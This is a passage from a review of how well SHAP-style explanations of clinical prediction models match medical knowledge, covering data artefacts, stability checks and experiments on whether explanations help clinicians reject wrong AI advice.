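In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues trained a model to predict death among 24,508 intensive-care patients in Boston from 17 inputs, including urea, white cells, sodium and bilirubin. The model consisted of 126 short rules, each of which picked out a group of patients. Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco then rated each group's risk against the average on a five-point scale, without seeing how many of its patients had died. This took them 41 minutes on average.

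Overall, the groups that the clinicians considered riskier did have more deaths. The researchers then examined the rules where the clinicians and the data disagreed most, and some of these exposed faults in the data. Patients with very low coma scores, which normally indicate deep unconsciousness, died less often than the clinicians expected. The database recorded the lowest score for everyone on a breathing tube, because staff couldn't test their responses. The death rate among patients who scored below 8 was 28% for those without a tube and 19% for those with one.

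In other cases the clinicians were wrong. They underestimated the danger of high urea and high bilirubin, which earlier research had linked to death, and overestimated the risk of being over 80 in otherwise stable patients.

A ranking of inputs by importance would not have revealed the most serious problem. The ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air a patient breathes ranked first in both a random forest and the clinicians' ratings. But 54% of patients had no value for it, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average. Nearly all of these patients had no breathing tube. In the random forest, the ratio therefore indicated who had a tube, while the clinicians had rated it as a measure of how well the lungs worked.

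Gennatas and colleagues recorded how much the answers to each rule varied but gave no overall figure for agreement between clinicians. *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* (Rongali, Rose and colleagues, 2020) reports such a figure. Rongali and colleagues trained a neural network to predict death and measured each input's importance by deleting it and rerunning the network. Five physicians who hadn't seen the results scored 30 diagnoses, drugs and abnormal laboratory results for clinical relevance.

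Five physicians assessed 12 items from one patient's record. The average correlation between two physicians was 0.71, with pairs ranging from 0.49 to 0.88. The network's average correlation with the physicians was 0.58, and a logistic regression's was 0.52. Leaving out the physician who agreed least with the others raised the network's average to 0.68. Rongali and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between 0.58 and 0.71, and take this as strong support for the network's ranking. But with so few items and physicians, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

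When they ranked items by importance across all patients, the correlation turned negative, at −0.37 for laboratory results. They say the likely reason is that many serious risk factors are rare. Physicians rate a rare but deadly abnormality as highly relevant, even though it adds little to an importance score averaged over thousands of patients. For a fair comparison, researchers would ask doctors how dangerous a result is when it occurs, then compare the answers with how much the result contributes to predictions for the patients who have it.

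A few shared markers can also be weaker evidence than they seem. In *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared a SHAP ranking with the average ratings of three paediatricians, but don't report how well the paediatricians agreed with one another. The two top-ten lists shared three items: heart disease, neuropsychological disease and lowest systolic blood pressure. They present this as evidence that clinical reasoning can explain the model. But if both lists drew on the same 41 inputs, two random top tens would share at least three items about 46% of the time.

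The disagreements between the paediatricians and the model were more informative. The paediatricians rated immune deficiency and solid tumours as major risks, but the model gave them very little weight. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors treat these children early, which keeps them out of intensive care. This would be the same effect that made asthma look protective in the older pneumonia data.

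The result of checking a model against medical knowledge can depend on the explanation method as well as the model. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (2023), which used mostly vital signs, found poor to moderate agreement between three methods on which inputs mattered most. Two of the methods each listed at least three of the predictors that experts had suggested. The standard for comparison also varies. *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics* (2024) uses both clinical guidelines and physicians' opinions. Guidelines are useful because they are written independently of the model, but they rarely specify how risk changes across a marker's range.

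### Agreement after seeing the explanation

People agree much more readily with an explanation that is already in front of them. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff looked at 18 images of blood cells, each with a prediction and a SHAP-based explanation. On average, they agreed or somewhat agreed with 96.9% of the explanations. A survey like this would be more informative if it included some deliberately wrong explanations.

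In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi showed five clinicians the explanations for a model that identified which of 233 patients were in remission. The clinicians' average ratings of how well the explanations matched clinical experience and established principles were 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5. The researchers acknowledge that one of the model's inputs, current HbA1c (a measure of average blood glucose), is part of the definition of remission.

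Their discussion of one patient's waterfall plot shows how easy it is to find a medical reason after seeing the result. The patient's HbA1c of 5.5% lowered the predicted chance of remission, which they attribute to "persisting hyperglycemia", although 5.5% is normal. Someone who had written down "below 6.5% favours remission" before seeing the plot would have recorded a mismatch.

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) scores models on their agreement with experts. A model that relies on haemoglobin and ferritin to predict iron deficiency is rated more interpretable and trustworthy than one that relies on a marker with no clear clinical rationale. But doctors diagnose iron deficiency from ferritin, so the score would reward a model for using the same test that determined its labels. It would also penalise a chart for revealing that a model relies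 on an artefact.

### Repeating the pattern

A developer resamples by drawing patients at random from the original dataset to make a new one of the same size, in which some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The model is then retrained on the new dataset. If the albumin curve slopes the same way in nearly all of a few hundred repetitions, the slope doesn't depend on a handful of unusual patients. The software that Lengerich and colleagues used for their additive curve models resamples automatically and can draw a confidence band around each curve.

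In *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, an input counted as stable if it ranked in the top ten in at least 90 of 100 resamples of 165 patients, kept its direction in at least 85, and varied by less than 30% in the size of its contribution. CRP, lactate dehydrogenase and the other three leading inputs passed easily. However, the steps the paper lists don't include retraining the model, which was the larger source of instability in Caraker and colleagues' experiments.

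A ranking of markers can be stable at the top but unstable lower down. In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, age ranked first in nearly every resample, but the ranks of total cholesterol, vitamin D and several other inputs varied by ten or more places, partly because importance is divided among correlated inputs. Those data therefore couldn't be used to test a doctor's expectation that cholesterol would rank, for example, twelfth.

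Resampling can't exclude the ward explanation, because nearly every resample includes patients from the high-dependency ward. Data from another hospital can exclude it if that hospital orders albumin differently. For example, if every patient has albumin measured on admission, having a result no longer identifies a ward. A hospital that orders albumin the same way as the first could reproduce the artefact, as happened at Greifswald with the Leipzig blood-count series.

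*Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality* compares SHAP rankings in three intensive-care databases, two from the same Boston hospital and the third from many hospitals. Platelets, urea nitrogen and glucose were the top three laboratory markers in all three. Albumin consistently ranked near the bottom. This seems to conflict with the formula for death in hospital that Meirman and colleagues derived from one of those databases, which includes albumin squared. Both results can be right, because the models had different inputs and patients. Even a consistently low rank only describes what a marker adds to a particular set of inputs.

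### Removing the suspected artefact

To test the ward explanation directly, the team can compare patients within each ward. Suppose that 20% of patients on the high-dependency ward develop an infection and 4% of patients elsewhere do, whatever their albumin:

| Patients | Low albumin | Normal albumin or no result |
|---|---|---|
| High-dependency ward | 120 of 600 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Other wards | 36 of 900 (4%) | 324 of 8,100 (4%) |
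| All wards | 156 of 1,500 (10.4%) | 404 of 8,500 (4.8%) |

In the combined data, patients with low albumin have more than twice the risk of other patients, although albumin makes no difference within any single ward. If the figures for the high-dependency ward were 24% and 14% instead, the ward couldn't fully explain the difference in risk.

To test whether the model relies on the artefact, the team shuffles the albumin results among the tested patients on each ward and leaves the untested patients blank. This destroys the information in individual values but preserves who had the test and where. If the AUROC stays at 0.80, the model was using albumin mainly to identify the ward. If it falls to 0.75, individual values mattered too.

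Deleting albumin and retraining shows only whether the model can do without it. A small loss of accuracy may just mean that the retrained model uses another input instead. When Algeffari and colleagues deleted single inputs measured at the same time as remission, the AUROC fell by at most 0.055, from 0.889 to 0.834. Deleting all nine such inputs lowered it to 0.760. The test set had only 23 patients, so these figures are imprecise, but deleting inputs one at a time can understate how much a model depends on them as a group.

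### Planting a known artefact

A developer can also add an artefact to the training data on purpose and check whether the explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, not blood data. Their artefacts were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In one version, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of all children who hadn't reached puberty, then trained a neural network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as flawed only if adding the tag to other X-rays switched more than 85% of the predictions to "pre-puberty".

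The explanations usually highlighted the tag when the researchers examined tagged images and knew what to look for. They worked much less well for the blurred background. They also tended to highlight the tag even when the network ignored it, so a developer would have suspected a sound model.

In a separate experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who got no hint about the artefact didn't clearly reject the flawed classifiers, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who got a hint, only the ones using a method that tests for a named concept clearly rejected them. Participants who saw a heat map of important pixels gave a median rating of 3 out of 5, with or without the hint.

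*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also concerns neural networks, argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect artefacts the user doesn't know about. Some of the problems that Adebayo and colleagues found shouldn't affect boosted trees, since an exact interventional SHAP value is zero for any input the model ignores. But doctors probably still need to know what to look for with boosted trees, because a bar labelled "albumin" gives them no reason to suspect that the patient's ward is involved.

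The same experiment would be easy to run on a blood panel. A developer could copy the training data, delete the albumin results of most uninfected patients so that simply having a result predicts infection, and retrain the model on the altered copy. Doctors who don't know about the change would then look at the charts and say whether they would use the model.

### When a mismatch is a discovery

If an unexpected pattern passes these checks, it may reflect biology that nobody had noticed. Confirming this requires evidence from outside the model. For example, researchers could measure albumin daily in patients who start out well and see whether it falls before other signs of infection appear.

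John Higgins's group at Massachusetts General Hospital has used attribution to look for new biology in blood counts. For each count, an analyser measures the optical properties of more than 50,000 individual cells, but the hospital uses only a few summary figures. Tozzo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer-based artificial intelligence on single-cell clinical data for homeostatic mechanism inference*, used the single-cell measurements from 402,490 people. They trained neural networks to predict the size of each person's red cell, white cell and platelet populations from samples of 1,000 cells. Because every sample was the same size, the networks could not infer the answer from the number of cells. They explained 70 to 82% of the variation between people, whereas boosted trees using the standard summary figures explained less than 20%.

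To find out which cells mattered, the team estimated a Shapley value for each cell. Calculating exact values would have taken far too long, so they used FastSHAP, which trains a second neural network to estimate all the values in one pass. This network learns from a stand-in model that can make predictions from incomplete sets of cells.

Some of the resulting maps agreed with known physiology. For example, the region of the red-cell plot that contains newly made cells raised the predicted size of the red-cell population. The maps also agreed with a removal test, which is evidence that they were faithful to the networks. For platelet counts, the plot containing the platelets mattered in both, and the other plots hardly did.

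Hospitals use part of the white-cell plot to detect "left shift", an excess of immature white cells that often accompanies bacterial infection. Unexpectedly, cells near the top of that region raised the predicted haemoglobin and cells near the bottom lowered it. The team defined a new marker, "Down Shift", that anyone with the cell data can calculate without the neural network. On average, people with Down Shift had haemoglobin 0.67 g/dL lower than people without it. People with both shifts were more likely to receive many new diagnoses over the next 30 days than people with either one alone.

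The haemoglobin difference is weak confirmation because it repeats the pattern that suggested the marker, in the same group of people. The new diagnoses and two tests for inflammation, sedimentation rate and CRP, are better evidence because they were not inputs to the networks. The sedimentation rate was raised in 54% of patients overall and 68% of those with Down Shift, but anaemia also raises it, so lower haemoglobin could account for some of that gap. Anaemia doesn't raise CRP in the same way, and CRP differed only slightly, being raised in 15% of patients overall and 18% of those with Down Shift. The analysis of new diagnoses adjusted for age, sex and white cell count but not for haemoglobin.

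All the data came from one hospital and one model of analyser. Tozzo and colleagues say that follow-up studies would have to establish causes, that Down Shift still needs prospective validation, and that other analysers would need their own definition of it. Down Shift has some independent support but hasn't been through the fourth of the six steps.

### Building the expectation into the model

Developers can also force a model to match medical knowledge. A monotonic constraint allows the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a marker rises. With a constraint that risk can't rise with albumin, boosted-tree software rejects any split that would give the higher-albumin branch a higher score, and it limits later splits so that they can't reverse the order. The finished model never predicts a higher risk for a higher albumin if the other inputs stay the same.

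A monotonic constraint forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a marker rises. It removes bumps caused by small numbers of patients and can prevent a model from treating a creatinine of 8 as safer than one of 4. It is unsuitable for potassium or white cells, which are dangerous at both extremes. The constraint also sets the curve's direction regardless of the data, so that direction is not evidence that the model learned anything medically sound.

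Developers can inspect each curve in an additive curve model and then flatten, redraw or delete it. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* for a model trained on 15,589 intensive-care stays in Münster. Two senior physicians and the developer agreed in advance on what would count as a problem, then reviewed the curves together and removed those they considered unsound. The AUROC was 0.681 with 80 curves before the inspection and 0.680 for the final model, which used 67 inputs. When the researchers retrained the model on records from Boston, it did almost as well as boosted trees (0.760 against 0.772). Because they retrained it, the Boston result supports the method but doesn't test the Münster curves.

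Medical knowledge can also help a model stay accurate when the data change. Gennatas and colleagues dropped the rules on which clinicians' judgment differed most from the data. Accuracy fell on test patients from the original database, where the faulty patterns still held, but rose on a recoded version of the same records and on patients from later years. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made the model too simple, and its accuracy fell again.

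The main danger in all of these methods is that a correlated marker can reproduce the effect that was removed. Suppose the team decides that the albumin pattern is an artefact, deletes albumin and retrains the model. Total protein includes albumin, so the two tend to fall together. In a linear model with both inputs on the same scale and a correlation of 0.9, total protein would take on 90% of albumin's weight and reproduce 81% of the variation in its effect. The chart would no longer show albumin, and a doctor would see a modest, harmless-looking bar for total protein.

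Flattening the albumin curve without retraining avoids this transfer, but the total protein curve keeps any part of the effect it had already learned. A monotonic constraint can also shift an effect to another marker. If the model can't lower the predicted risk at very high creatinine, it can lower it at very high urea instead.

The team can check for a hidden effect by trying to predict the suspected artefact from the remaining inputs. Gennatas and colleagues could identify patients with breathing tubes with 97% accuracy from their model's inputs, although none of those inputs recorded breathing tubes. If the remaining blood results identify patients on the high-dependency ward that well, the model can still use the ward to predict infection, even though the chart shows no bar for albumin.

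## Experiments and interviews with clinicians

A chart can describe a sound model correctly and still not help the doctor who reads it. Researchers have looked for a benefit by interviewing clinicians, collecting ratings, and giving them cases to decide. Together, these studies have measured whether clinicians like an explanation, trust the model, follow its advice, and decide correctly.

Following advice is easy to confuse with deciding correctly, because good advice is usually right. Suppose a doctor and a model give opposite answers on whether each of 100 patients has sepsis, so exactly one answer is right for each patient. Without an explanation, the doctor switches to the model's answer half the time, and an explanation that is only persuasive raises this to 80%, regardless of which answer is right. An informative explanation helps the doctor notice errors, so the doctor switches in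 70% of the cases where the model is right and in only 20% of those where it is wrong.

| Explanation | Correct decisions if the model is right about 60 of the 100 | Correct decisions if the model is right about 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Persuasive | 56 | 44 |
| Informative | 74 | 76 |

When the model is accurate, an explanation that merely persuades clinicians to follow its advice can seem to help them. An experiment can reveal this only if it includes cases where the advice is wrong and counts them separately.

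Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against one's own information. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A doctor who sees CRP at the top of a chart explaining a sepsis score could accept a wrong score because the chart looks sensible, which would be automation bias, or treat the chart as support for a diagnosis already made, which would be confirmation bias.

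### Ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19

CORONET, a random forest, helps clinicians decide whether to admit a patient who has both cancer and COVID-19. It gives a score from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge below 1.0 and admission above it. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues tested it with 23 health professionals, 18 of them doctors, in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023). Each participant used a description, vital signs and blood results to decide whether to admit each of ten invented patients.

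For the first five patients, participants saw only the recommendation and the score on a coloured bar. For the other five, they also saw a bar chart of SHAP contributions and a scatter plot that placed the patient among those used to build the model, whose points were coloured by outcome. Everyone saw the same patients in the same order.

Participants answered the same questions about the tool after each set of five. Their satisfaction, trust and understanding did not change significantly overall, although about a third became more satisfied with the explanation and about a quarter became less satisfied. When the model agreed with them, 22% felt more reassured than before and 35% felt less reassured. Most (78%) found the bar chart easy to interpret, but 57% said their understanding of when and why the model goes wrong had not improved, and another 17% said it had got worse.

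The researchers designed two of the patient cases so that the model's advice would be wrong. Daniel had received chemotherapy for lymphoma three days earlier and now had kidney problems and tumour lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells release their contents into the blood. Christine also needed admission because of recent chemotherapy. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, so it recommended sending both home. Fifteen of the 23 participants (65%) followed this advice for Daniel, whose case was shown without an explanation of the model's advice, and 11 (48%) followed it for Christine, whose case included one. When the model's advice was right, participants made the correct decision almost 90% of the time.

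These figures can't establish that the explanation prevented mistakes. Participants saw Daniel only without an explanation and Christine only with one, so Christine's need for admission may have been easier to recognise. They also saw her later, when they had more practice with the tool and perhaps less patience with the questionnaire. Wysocki and colleagues consider the cases similarly difficult, but testing that would have required a different design, such as showing each patient with an explanation to a random half of the participants and without one to the other half.

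The difference of four people is also small enough to be due to chance. Even if those four were the only participants whose answers differed between the two patients, an exact test for paired answers would give a p-value of 0.125.

The SHAP chart also probably could not have exposed the error, because it had no bar for a complication of chemotherapy that the model doesn't consider.

The researchers also timed each decision. The table gives the medians:

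| What participants saw | Decision agreed with the model | Decision went against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations may speed up agreement through confirmation bias, but may also make people think longer before they disagree, which could reduce automation bias. The decision times fit this account but don't establish it. Practice alone would make later decisions faster, and the rise from 61 to 84 seconds was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Harder cases may also have led participants both to think longer and to disagree more. Nine participants spent less than six minutes on all ten patients, which left little time to study a chart.

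Before the test, 20 of the 23 said they wanted to know which inputs contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain the recommendation was. CORONET doesn't show this uncertainty.

### Advice changed the dose, but the explanation didn't

A stronger design appears in Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis taken from Boston records. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients under four conditions:

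- the patient's data alone
- the data and the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data and a dose recommended by the AI Clinician, a system trained on 17,083 intensive-care patients
- the data, the same recommendation and an explanation.

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, which avoids the main problem with the CORONET comparison. The researchers measured how far the doses differed, in either direction, from those doctors chose with the data alone.

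| Added information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| Recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation changed prescriptions significantly with or without the explanation, and adding the explanation made no substantial difference. Other doctors' doses had no statistically significant effect. Doctors spent about as long on each case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), so they may not have studied it closely.

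This result may not apply to SHAP charts. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This showed how the patient was typical of the group, not which values had raised or lowered the dose. Some doctors said the listed measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

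The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 on average. Neither these ratings nor a doctor's attitude to AI predicted how closely the doctor followed the explained recommendations. The experiment can't show whether any of the changes were improvements, because there is no agreed correct dose for such patients.

The group later moved to a hospital simulation suite to test unsafe advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 19 intensive-care doctors each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. They told a researcher playing a nurse what they would prescribe. A large screen then showed a recommendation with four explanations, and the doctors could change their prescriptions. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and for two of the six patients the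 recommended doses were dangerously high or low.

Doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses fixated on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. The doctors rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but apparently not because they studied the explanations more.

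However, the explanations were unlikely to help, because each patient's four explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe and so gave no specific clue to the error. The experiment also had no condition without explanations. The doctors still rated the explanations at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations. Doctors disliked the explanations in one experiment and liked them in the other, but their ratings did not predict their behaviour in either.

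### Why clinicians like SHAP charts

Interviews can show what clinicians want and where they misread a chart. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany. They looked at a prototype that predicts decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, from seven blood values. These include haemoglobin, creatinine, sodium and NT-proBNP, which rises when the heart is under strain.

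Each participant saw three explanations of the same patient's prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals (changes to the blood values that would have changed the prediction), and an "anchor" (a short rule stating that two of the values were enough to put the patient in the high-risk range). Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, many because the bars gave a quick overview. Ten said the chart matched their own reasoning. One cardiologist had correctly expected NT-proBNP to matter most.

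That agreement is weak evidence about the model. Two senior cardiologists had already reviewed the patient and the explanations for clinical plausibility, so an implausible chart would probably not have reached the interviews. The participants also saw only one patient and made no treatment decision. They didn't always value a familiar explanation, and the internist dismissed the two-value rule because it stated what any specialist already knew.

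Participants asked for several kinds of information that a standard SHAP chart lacks. They wanted normal ranges, since the bars compare a patient with the model's baseline population rather than with healthy people. They also wanted to see how values had changed. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little alone, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

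In the interviews, seven participants were unsure about parts of the SHAP chart, such as what a SHAP value is, though a brief explanation usually resolved this. Six mistook the counterfactual rows for measurements over time. One cardiologist worried that a row showing a lower risk at a higher haemoglobin might prompt someone to give an inappropriate transfusion.

Favourable ratings are common in medical imaging too. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 22 explicit assessments of whether clinicians found explanations useful in their work, and 20 were positive. Because nearly all the ratings are favourable, they can't do much to separate good explanations from bad ones.

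### Feeling that one understands

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested whether 94 members of the public and 69 medical students understood the numbers on a chart as well as they thought they did. The participants read about invented patients whose risk of stomach or gullet cancer came from QCancer, a formula that uses symptoms, age, smoking and other risk factors.

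The team compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which replaces one input with a healthy person's value and reports how much the predicted risk changes. In their example, a 65-year-old smoker has a predicted risk of 31.9%. Her risk would be 30.8 percentage points lower without her difficulty in swallowing, and 28.7 points lower if she were 40. Each figure has a clear meaning, but the six shown for her add up to 108 points, far more than her whole risk, so they don't divide up the prediction as SHAP contributions do.

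Some participants saw the Occlusion-1 figures as a chart and others as sentences. Everyone also saw a SHAP chart. They rated their own understanding from 0 to 10:

| Participants | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Members of the public felt they understood the text better than the chart, though both gave the same numbers. For them, the format mattered more than the explanation method. Among the students, the only statistically clear difference was between the text and the SHAP chart. The results for trust were less consistent. The public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, while the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more. The researchers didn't test SHAP in sentences because they saw no simple way to put its averages into words.

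Participants then chose which of four descriptions correctly defined the percentages they had seen. The students' estimated success rate was about 25% for SHAP, the same as guessing, and nearer 40% for Occlusion-1, but the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. Most students therefore misunderstood the percentages, even though 86% had correctly named the most important input, the one with the longest bar, for at least three of their four patients.

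Rago and colleagues also describe earlier work with British general practitioners. QCancer scores changed the doctors' inclination to refer a patient 26% of the time but reversed the decision only 3% of the time. In a follow-up study, adding a chart of each factor's weight did not increase the doctors' trust in the scores or use of them.

### Agreeing with wrong predictions

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), a study in Pavia, Italy, recorded which explanations doctors preferred and how often they accepted a model's errors. Five infectious-disease specialists and five emergency doctors each reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients from their own hospital. Models had predicted whether each patient should go to hospital or stay at home, using CRP, white cells, symptoms, existing illnesses and chest X-ray findings.

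The doctors saw three explanations for every patient: a SHAP bar chart, a small decision tree fitted to similar cases, and a Bayesian network, which is a readable model that shows how its inputs are linked. SHAP was the most popular, but preferences depended on specialty. Infectious-disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their reviews, while emergency doctors preferred it in 44% and the tree in 36%. An emergency doctor who thought aloud during the test said the tree resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors already follow in their heads. The two doctors who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and over 30 on each tree.

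Half of the predictions were wrong. The doctors knew that some were wrong, but on average they agreed with 86% of all predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of possible automation bias.

However, the figure may exaggerate the problem. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which wasn't necessarily what the patient needed. The think-aloud sessions suggested that many of these patients were borderline. The researchers also showed every doctor the five correct predictions first, so that early errors wouldn't turn them against the explanations, which gave the doctors time to start trusting the model. The doctors didn't record a decision before seeing the advice or judge any case without an explanation. The 86% is therefore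 only an acceptance rate, and the study doesn't show how much the explanations contributed to it.

### Two large tests with images

The largest experiments on explanations and wrong advice used medical images instead of blood results. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians cope with a systematically biased model. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 US hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Participants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

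When clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with image-based explanations, their diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without aid. This gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves, so it can't be credited to the explanations alone. When clinicians saw a biased model's predictions, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

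In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, an experiment with photographs of skin conditions. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care doctors. Participants saw AI predictions alone or with an explanation, which could be similar images, a heat map of important regions, or reasons written by a large language model.

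The written reasons affected lay people most. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4% with written reasons, more than with predictions alone (Digital Health Insights, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with written reasons and by 14.6% with predictions alone. If these are percentage points, AI advice with written reasons improves lay people's overall accuracy only when the AI is right in more than about 61% of cases, because 13.4 × 0.61 ≈ 21.1 × 0.39.

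Doctors resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% when it came with written reasons, but the difference was not statistically significant. The written reasons did bring doctors' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, which is useful if it prompts them to seek a second opinion when they need one. The comparison with lay people is less direct, though, because the tasks differed. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses.

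These effects may differ in size for blood tests. A heat map marks a region but doesn't show what is wrong there, whereas a SHAP chart lists each marker by name, which could make an absurd reason easier to notice. But seeing CRP listed could also reassure clinicians more than a coloured patch on an X-ray does.

### What each study measured

The table lists the main measurements in each study. A dash means that the outcome wasn't among them.

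| Study | Liking | Trust | Following advice | Correct decisions | Comparison without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wysocki and colleagues | Satisfaction ratings | Ratings | Yes | Yes, against two oncologists' judgement | Yes, but with different patients |
| Nagendran and colleagues, prescribing | Usefulness ratings | – | Change in dose | – | Yes, same patients |
| Nagendran and colleagues, simulation | Usefulness ratings | – | Change in dose | Only whether doctors rejected unsafe advice | No |
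| Haas and colleagues | Interviews and rankings | Interviews | – | – | No |
| Rago and colleagues | – | Ratings | – | –, but tested understanding | No |
| Bergomi and colleagues | Ratings and preferences | – | Stated agreement | Only against past hospital decisions | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues | – | – | – | Yes | Yes, randomised |
| *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* | – | Confidence in own answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

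None of the studies that included blood results fairly compared how many correct decisions clinicians made with and without an explanation. The evidence that clinicians prefer SHAP is therefore much stronger than any evidence that it improves diagnosis from a blood panel.

### Beginners, doubtful cases and familiar markers

Explanations might be most useful to less experienced staff, who have the most to learn from seeing which markers matter, and in cases where a doctor is unsure. In a study by Wysocki and colleagues, 12 of the 23 participants rated CORONET as more helpful in uncertain cases once it came with an explanation, while five rated it as less helpful. Wysocki and colleagues conclude that there was strong evidence of a benefit in these cases, but the change fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056) and was in participants' ratings rather than their decisions.

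Participants who knew less about managing these patients found CORONET more helpful. But this correlation was already present when they had seen only the score, so they may have valued the advice itself.

Evidence from actual decisions is more encouraging, but much of it comes from tests in which the advice was correct. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who weren't radiologists read chest X-rays more accurately when advice came with an explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations also helped clinicians, but all the advice in that experiment was correct. When advice is always correct, an explanation that merely persuades people to follow it will always look beneficial. The skin study included wrong advice, and its least expert participants gained when the AI was right but lost even more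 when it was wrong.

Patients whom the doctor finds borderline are often close to the model's decision threshold too, where its advice is least reliable. A contribution chart doesn't show this, because it can draw the same long CRP bar for a sepsis risk just above the alarm threshold as for a much higher one. A statement of uncertainty, which nearly all the CORONET participants wanted, would address the doctor's doubt more directly.

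The case against relying on familiar markers is partly indirect. Flawed models also produce sepsis charts with CRP and white cells near the top, so seeing them there should hardly change a doctor's confidence in a score. The German interviews suggest that it does, since participants praised the SHAP chart for matching their expectations and said it increased their trust. No experiment described here tested whether doctors accept a wrong score more often when they see it with a familiar list of blood markers than when they see it alone. The faster agreement in the CORONET study is consistent with such an effect, but practice could also explain it.

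Experience may not reliably keep doctors from over-relying on a model. In Pavia, the more experienced doctors tended to agree with the model more, although with only ten doctors this could easily be chance. In the prescribing experiment, years of experience made little difference to how closely doctors followed the advice.

So far, the evidence that explanations falsely reassure doctors seems somewhat stronger than the evidence that they improve decisions, at least when the chart contains only markers the doctor expected. An explanation could still help readers who question the chart, such as a beginner who checks each listed marker against the patient or a specialist who notices one that doesn't belong.

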